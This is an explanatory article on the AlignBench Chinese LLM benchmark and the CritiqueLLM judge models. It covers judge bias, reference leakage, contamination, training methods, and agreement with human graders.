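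The evidence that the full prompt improves the written explanations is somewhat better. People compared explanations of the grades for 500 answers, and preferred the full prompt's to the plain prompt's in 58.3% of the comparisons that were not ties. About 370 comparisons were not ties, which gives a margin of error of five points either way, so the preference is probably real. The full prompt also beat the version with bands alone, by 63.4% to 36.6%. It is odd that this margin was larger than the one over the plain prompt, since people preferred the bands-only explanations to the plain ones, but sampling error could explain it.

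The system-level figure of 0.998 is also likely to fall for models that are closer in ability. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several English benchmarks' rankings of 23 models with those from Chatbot Arena. The benchmarks matched the Arena's human votes less closely than their makers had reported. On a scale where 1 means the same order, AlpacaEval reached 0.76 and Arena-Hard 0.91. The researchers think this is probably because they tested stronger models, which are harder to rank.

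The finding also applies beyond model judges. MixEval, which relies mostly on questions with known answers, had one of the largest declines. Liu, Liu and Cohan did not test AlignBench, and they warn that Chatbot Arena has its own biases.

### What the test leaves out and whom it may favour

AlignBench barely tests safety because it has no sensitive queries, so a model rarely has to decide whether to refuse. The score bands penalise harmful content, but responsibility is a separate dimension only for the 38 open-ended questions, where it mostly concerns whether advice is practical and takes account of risks. The benchmark also has no questions about long texts, a gap that Liu and colleagues list as one to fill.

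The difficulty filter may have lowered the scores of the three models it used, ChatGLM, GPT-3.5 and Sparkdesk, because a question was more likely to stay if one of them happened to answer it badly. An equally capable model that was not used in the filter would not have had this disadvantage. Nobody has measured the size of the effect.

Zhipu's part in building the test could favor its own models. Most of the questions came from ChatGLM's users, so Zhipu had the best supply of similar requests to train on. There is no evidence that it tuned its models to the test, and two OpenAI models ranked well ahead of its own. Since the questions and reference answers are public, any developer could now train on them, deliberately or by accident.

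GPT-4's double role is harder to dismiss. It drafted the reference answers and then graded other models by how close they came to them, which favors answers written in GPT-4's style. The human check only partly addresses this, because the human graders used the same reference answers. The bias probably matters little for the large gap in mathematics, where most answers are either right or wrong, but it could easily account for the 0.10-point gap between gpt-4-0613 and chatglm-turbo on language.

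### Adoption and the problem of changing judges

Developers of competing models adopted AlignBench. Liu and colleagues list ChatGLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, Baichuan and Abab, from six Chinese companies, among the models evaluated with it. From December 2023, developers could also submit their models' answers to a website, where CritiqueLLM graded them in about five minutes.

Scores are comparable only if the judge stays the same, and researchers can reproduce the 2023 ranking only while OpenAI keeps gpt-4-0613 available. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), for example, used GPT-4o as the judge when they reran the benchmark on newer models in *COIG-P*. The 2025 preprint cites limited computing resources as the reason for using GPT-4o.

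With the new judge, the small model ChatGLM3-6B scored 3.46, compared with 4.97 in the 2023 ranking. GPT-4o, judging its own answers, scored 6.93, which would make it look worse than gpt-4-0613, which scored 7.53 in 2023. The change of judge may not be the only reason the scores differ, because version 1.1 also corrected some of the reference answers. An AlignBench score means little unless the judge and the version of the data are specified.

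*COIG-P* introduced a dataset of about a million Chinese preference pairs, and its use of AlignBench shows another way scores can mislead. DPO training on the dataset raised Qwen2.5-7B from 5.90 to 6.02 and a model based on Llama 3 from 3.83 to 4.30. But the researchers had used AlignBench scores to decide how large the gap between a good and a bad answer had to be for a pair to enter the dataset, so the benchmark was no longer an independent test. GPT-4o, which graded the trained models, was also one of the eight models that scored answers for the dataset, so the trained models may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o scores highly.

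*OPERA* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for open-ended writing, uses only AlignBench's writing category and combines it with four other tests.

AlignMMBench, which appeared at ACL in 2025, extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. It has 1,054 images and 4,978 question-answer pairs in Chinese. Some questions form a conversation, such as one in which a user asks whether a picture is an ink painting or a watercolour and then asks for the evidence. The benchmark also words the same question in several ways to measure how consistent a model's answers are. It replaces GPT-4 as the judge with CritiqueVLM, a model the team trained from ChatGLM3-6B to follow written scoring rules. In the paper's tests, CritiqueVLM agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. Because the team controls this judge, a change at OpenAI cannot alter the scale, but a judge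 built from a ChatGLM model could favour related models, just as GPT-4 could favour its own relatives.

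## CritiqueLLM: training a model to write critiques

By late 2023, several teams had trained their own smaller judge models to avoid paying for GPT-4 and sending their data to OpenAI. They usually collected GPT-4's verdicts and trained a model to imitate them. Ke and colleagues found that judges trained this way write vague critiques, especially without a reference answer. Such critiques would fit almost any answer, so they give little help in telling a good one from a fair one.

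In one CritiqueLLM example, a user asks for a paragraph that expands a line of classical verse about withered vines, old trees and crows at dusk, to convey loneliness. The answer does this at length but ends with the narrator unafraid of loneliness and grateful for its lessons. Human graders gave it 3 out of 5. Without a reference answer, ChatGPT gave it 8 out of 10 and suggested adding factual data, which doesn't suit a lyrical passage. GPT-4 gave it 9 and suggested fresher metaphors. CritiqueLLM gave it 7 and pointed out that the hopeful ending works against the mood the user wanted. The example is hand-picked, but CritiqueLLM's main objection is the only one specific to this answer.

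### The first version: a study of size

CritiqueLLM exists in two versions with different base models and training data, so their results should be considered separately. The team made the first version, released in November 2023, by retraining ChatGLM2 models with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters.

ChatGPT expanded 706 seed questions into about 260,000, which the researchers filtered to 1,000. Ten models answered them, and GPT-4 graded the answers in two turns. In the first turn, it compared an answer with a reference. In the second, it rewrote the critique without mentioning the reference, and could change the score by at most one point. When the researchers had asked GPT-4 for grades without a reference, most scores had bunched near the top and bottom of the scale.

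Larger models agreed better with human graders on AlignBench answers:

| First version (2023) | Text-level, with reference | Text-level, without | System-level, with reference | System-level, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritiqueLLM-6B | 0.434 | 0.240 | 0.936 | 0.797 |
| CritiqueLLM-12B | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.950 | 0.909 |
| CritiqueLLM-66B | 0.591 | 0.428 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.503 | 0.995 | 0.987 |

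The abstract also reports that the largest model beat GPT-4 on three of eight task categories without references. The two were nearly tied on open-ended questions, at 0.489 to 0.485, but the lead was larger on advanced Chinese understanding, at 0.486 to 0.416.

The 6B model improved little after seeing about 60% of the training examples, and the 12B model after about 80%. Ke and colleagues suspected that the quality of the critiques, rather than the amount of data, had become the limit. For the version published at ACL in 2024, they changed how they made the critiques and trained only a 6B model.

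### Eval-Instruct: two routes to the same verdict

The new method, Eval-Instruct, first has GPT-4 critique single answers with a reference beside them, which is the kind of grading it does best. GPT-4 then converts those critiques into the harder kinds: comparisons of two answers, and critiques that don't mention a reference.

CritiqueLLM uses GPT-4 to turn critiques of individual answers, written with a reference, into reference-free comparisons of two answers. It does this in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 compares two answers using their critiques, then rewrites the comparison without the reference. In the second, GPT-4 removes the reference from each critique, then compares the answers using the rewritten critiques.

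The prompts limit how far GPT-4 can depart from its original grades. If two scores are far apart, the comparison should agree with them unless a critique contains an obvious error. If they are close, GPT-4 may choose the lower-scoring answer but must explain why. When GPT-4 removes the reference, it may still use facts from the reference, as long as readers cannot tell that one existed.

Suppose the question is which years are leap years. The reference answer is every fourth year, except century years not divisible by 400. Answer A gives this rule in one sentence. Answer B is longer and explains the Earth's orbit well, but lists 1900 as a leap year. GPT-4 gives A an 8 and B a 4, because listing 1900 contradicts the reference.

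On the compare-first route, GPT-4 writes that A is better because B breaks the reference's rule about century years. It then rewrites this critique to say that B is wrong about 1900, which is not divisible by 400. On the strip-first route, GPT-4 first rewrites B's critique as "the answer wrongly lists 1900", then compares the two answers and also prefers A. The routes agree, so the example stays in the training set.

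If the strip-first rewrite had softened the criticism of B to "slightly imprecise about exceptions", GPT-4 might have preferred B for its fuller explanation. The two routes would then have led to different winners, and the researchers would have dropped the example. They dropped 7.7% of examples for this reason. The check cannot catch mistakes in the original grades, because both routes start from them.

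The team trained ChatGLM3-6B on the remaining examples, about 36,000 in all, which covered single grades and comparisons, each with and without references. The first version needed separate models for grading with and without references, but the scripts in the CritiqueLLM repository run one model in all four modes.

The leap-year example also shows a risk in the method. The correction about 1900 came from the reference, but the finished critique reads as if the judge had made it without one. A small model can learn to write such corrections without learning the facts behind them, and may then make up errors or miss real ones.

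### Agreement with human graders

The published model's results on AlignBench fit that worry:

| Published version (2024) | Text-level, with reference | Text-level, without | System-level, with reference | System-level, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritiqueLLM (6B) | 0.555 | 0.366 | 0.995 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

CritiqueLLM's text-level correlation is 88% of GPT-4's with a reference and 70% without one. Removing the reference lowers the correlation by 0.189 for CritiqueLLM and 0.106 for GPT-4, so CritiqueLLM depends more on the reference. The result is still respectable for a model that can run on a single graphics card.

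The tie with GPT-4 at system level is much weaker evidence, because it was measured on the same eight models as AlignBench's human check, and those models differ widely in quality. JudgeLM-13B, another open judge, reached 0.984 on these models when given references.

Ke and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison on AlignBench answers and two other datasets with human verdicts, AUTO-J's Eval-P and LLMEval. They measured how often each judge agreed with people and how consistent its verdicts were. They report that CritiqueLLM outperformed ChatGPT and the open judges overall, but claim parity with GPT-4 only for system-level results in pointwise grading.

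In one of the paper's pairwise examples, a user asks a chatbot whether researchers will ever be able to give it consciousness. One answer describes the state of AI research, and the other says that the chatbot is code and has no desires. People and CritiqueLLM both chose the first answer, which CritiqueLLM credited for giving more background. GPT-4 chose the second because it was more direct. Neither answer really makes a prediction, so the choice between them is a matter of taste. Some of the disagreement between judges and people will be of this kind.

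### Critiques as advice

A grade is useful for ranking models, but a good critique should also help a model improve its answer. To test this, the researchers gave ChatGPT critiques of its own answers and asked it to revise them. GPT-4 then scored the originals and the revisions against references.

| Source of the critique (published version) | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 6.385 |
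| ChatGPT | 6.300 |
| CritiqueLLM | 6.530 |
| GPT-4 | 6.545 |

CritiqueLLM's critiques improved ChatGPT's answers almost as much as GPT-4's did, while ChatGPT's own critiques made them slightly worse. But the gain from CritiqueLLM's critiques is only 0.145 points on a ten-point scale. All four averages are multiples of 0.005, which suggests a sample of 200 answers. If revision typically moved a score by about two points in either direction, the standard error would be about 0.14, as large as the gain. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and CritiqueLLM was trained on GPT-4's critiques, so some of the improvement may come from changes that GPT-4 rates more highly than other graders would.

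Revision with CritiqueLLM's critiques lowered the scores on logic, mathematics and advanced Chinese understanding. Logic and mathematics scores also fell in the first version, where the researchers traced failures to misleading comments on the reasoning steps. Such comments do more damage than wrong comments about style, because a mistake about one step of a proof can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. In that earlier experiment, GPT-4's critiques lowered ChatGPT's logic score from 5.345 to 4.345, and those from the 66B CritiqueLLM lowered it to 4.483.

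### Changing the judge on AlignBench

The first AlignBench paper presented CritiqueLLM as a substitute for GPT-4 that could recover "95% of GPT-4's evaluation ability". Liu and colleagues graded all 17 models with both GPT-4 and CritiqueLLM, so the two rankings can be compared.

At first sight it does very little. The two sets of overall scores have a correlation of 0.985, and most models keep their places or move by one. But the distance between particular models changes a great deal:

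| | GPT-4 as judge | CritiqueLLM as judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613, overall | 7.53 | 6.83 |
| chatglm-turbo, overall | 6.24 | 6.36 |
| Lead of gpt-4-0613, overall | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| Lead in reasoning | 2.47 | 1.42 |
| Lead in language | 0.10 | −0.47 |

GPT-4's lead shrinks by almost two thirds, and chatglm-turbo moves ahead on language tasks. Another Zhipu model, chatglm-pro, goes from 0.25 points behind gpt-3.5-turbo to 0.05 ahead.

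Self-enhancement bias would produce this pattern, but it could be in either judge. Suppose GPT-4 inflates its own lead by $b_G$ points, and CritiqueLLM, a retrained ChatGLM, shrinks that lead by $b_C$. If nothing else differs between the judges, then

$$1.29 - 0.47 = b_G + b_C = 0.82$$

The two leads give only the sum. GPT-4 could account for all 0.82 points, CritiqueLLM could, or they could share it in any proportion.

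When CritiqueLLM replaces GPT-4 as the judge, the ten models from neither family lose 0.16 points on average. The three OpenAI models lose 0.51, and the four ChatGLM models gain 0.04. If both judges score those ten models fairly, each favours models from its own family. But part of the change may instead reflect judging ability, because more than half of the lead GPT-4 loses comes from mathematics and logic, where a 6B or even a 66B judge may be worse at recognising a correct solution.

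Human scores are a better guide, and the first CritiqueLLM paper reports some for GPT-4 and for three ChatGLM models averaged together. Ke and colleagues inferred bias because each judge scored its own family above the human mark. That doesn't show bias by itself, because every judge also scored the other family above the human mark. The gap between the families is more informative. GPT-4 led by 1.77 points in the human scores, by 2.14 in its own scores, and by 1.54, 1.09 and 0.84 in those from the 66B, 12B and 6B versions of CritiqueLLM. So GPT-4 seems to have overstated its lead somewhat, while CritiqueLLM understated it, badly at the smaller sizes. The human graders used a scale from 1 to 5, so their scores must have been rescaled, and the exact gap depends on how.

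Liu and colleagues do not say which size of CritiqueLLM graded the 17 models, or how they got the 95% figure. The closest match in the first CritiqueLLM paper is the text-level correlation of the 66B model with references, which is 94% of GPT-4's. The 95% figure certainly doesn't describe the published 6B model. The final AlignBench paper dropped the claim, but the project's page still included it in March 2025.

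On the same page, the developers promised to give researchers access to CritiqueLLM through "accessible APIs", interfaces that a program can call. Researchers got the submission form on the AlignBench website instead. The project's instructions for running the benchmark from a program require a GPT-4 key and describe no equivalent for CritiqueLLM. But researchers can run the smaller judge, thu-coai's *CritiqueLLM-6B*, themselves. It is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

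### What other teams found about critique models

Teams outside Tsinghua soon began testing critiques directly. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on nine tasks, including translation, chat, mathematics and code. GPT-4 graded the critiques against reference critiques that people had corrected. Following AlignBench, the team fixed the reference's score at 8 out of 10. The main comparison of specialised critics does not include CritiqueLLM, and the team left Chinese for later, so the results bear on the general approach of training a small model on GPT-4's critiques.

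GPT-4-turbo's written critiques scored 7.84, while those of three specialised 13B critics scored only between 3.31 and 4.21. The researchers conclude that critique training works because these models beat the much larger Llama-2-70B. Their figures support this only for Auto-J, the best of the three. UltraCM only tied with Llama-2-70B on written critiques (4.12), and its numerical scores tracked human scores less well than those of Llama-2-13B without critique training.

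*CriticEval* also found that models have trouble critiquing reasoning. On mathematics and code, they averaged 13.0% accuracy when they revised answers using their own critiques, 14.4% when they revised without a critique, and 43.7% when they used human-corrected critiques. The most common fault in the models' critiques was missing an error. Good answers were the hardest to criticise because nearly half of their errors were subtle, compared with 9% in poor answers.

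MetaCritique, another test from 2024, breaks a critique into separate claims and checks each one. This can reveal when a critique gives a sensible score for false reasons, which correlation with human scores cannot do.

In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that critiques from a single teacher model such as GPT-4 often contain flaws that limit any model trained on them. This objection applies to Eval-Instruct, because GPT-4 writes the first critique, rewrites it and supplies both verdicts for the consistency check. CompassJudger-2 (2025) relies less on imitation and trains its judge on verdicts that can be checked against a known result.

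### From one grade to a checklist

The CoAI group's later critic, *IF-CRITIC*, checks whether an answer does each thing the user asked for, which is a narrower task than CritiqueLLM's. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) first train a model to turn a request into a checklist. A request for a notice in three paragraphs, under 100 words and without the word "free", would give three items. IF-CRITIC then explains and decides, in a single pass, whether the answer meets each one. Earlier methods usually called a large model once per item, which takes a lot of computation when a developer has to grade many thousands of answers during training.

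The group's methods had changed by the time it built this training data. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote several critiques of each answer. Two other models, including Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, checked every explanation and whether it matched the verdict, and the team discarded the 11.3% that failed. Language models count badly, so the team used Python scripts to measure lengths, and DeepSeek-R1 corrected its critiques to match the measurements. A majority vote settled each verdict, and the team dropped items on which fewer than three quarters of the critiques agreed. People inspected 353 of the remaining verdicts and found that 96% were correct, as were 92% of the explanations.

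After ordinary training on these critiques, the team applied DPO to pairs that differ only where the model had made a wrong decision. If IF-CRITIC misjudges the word limit but gets the other two items right, the preferred critique replaces only the passage about length and keeps the other two. The model therefore learns from the mistake rather than from incidental differences in wording.

The resulting verdicts can also serve as a reward for training other models. For an answer judged on $n$ items, where $j_k$ is 1 if the answer meets item $k$ and 0 if it does not, the reward is

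$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

A notice that meets two of its three requirements gets 0.67. Wen and colleagues report that, on four tests, IF-CRITIC was better than OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at judging whether such requirements were met. They also report that training with its rewards improved models more, and took less computation, than training with other strong critics.

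That is a stronger result than CritiqueLLM ever had against GPT-4, but on an easier kind of question. There is a definite answer to whether a notice has three paragraphs, unlike whether a paragraph conveys loneliness. The reward also weights every item equally and ignores anything the user didn't state, so a dull or inaccurate notice can still score 1.
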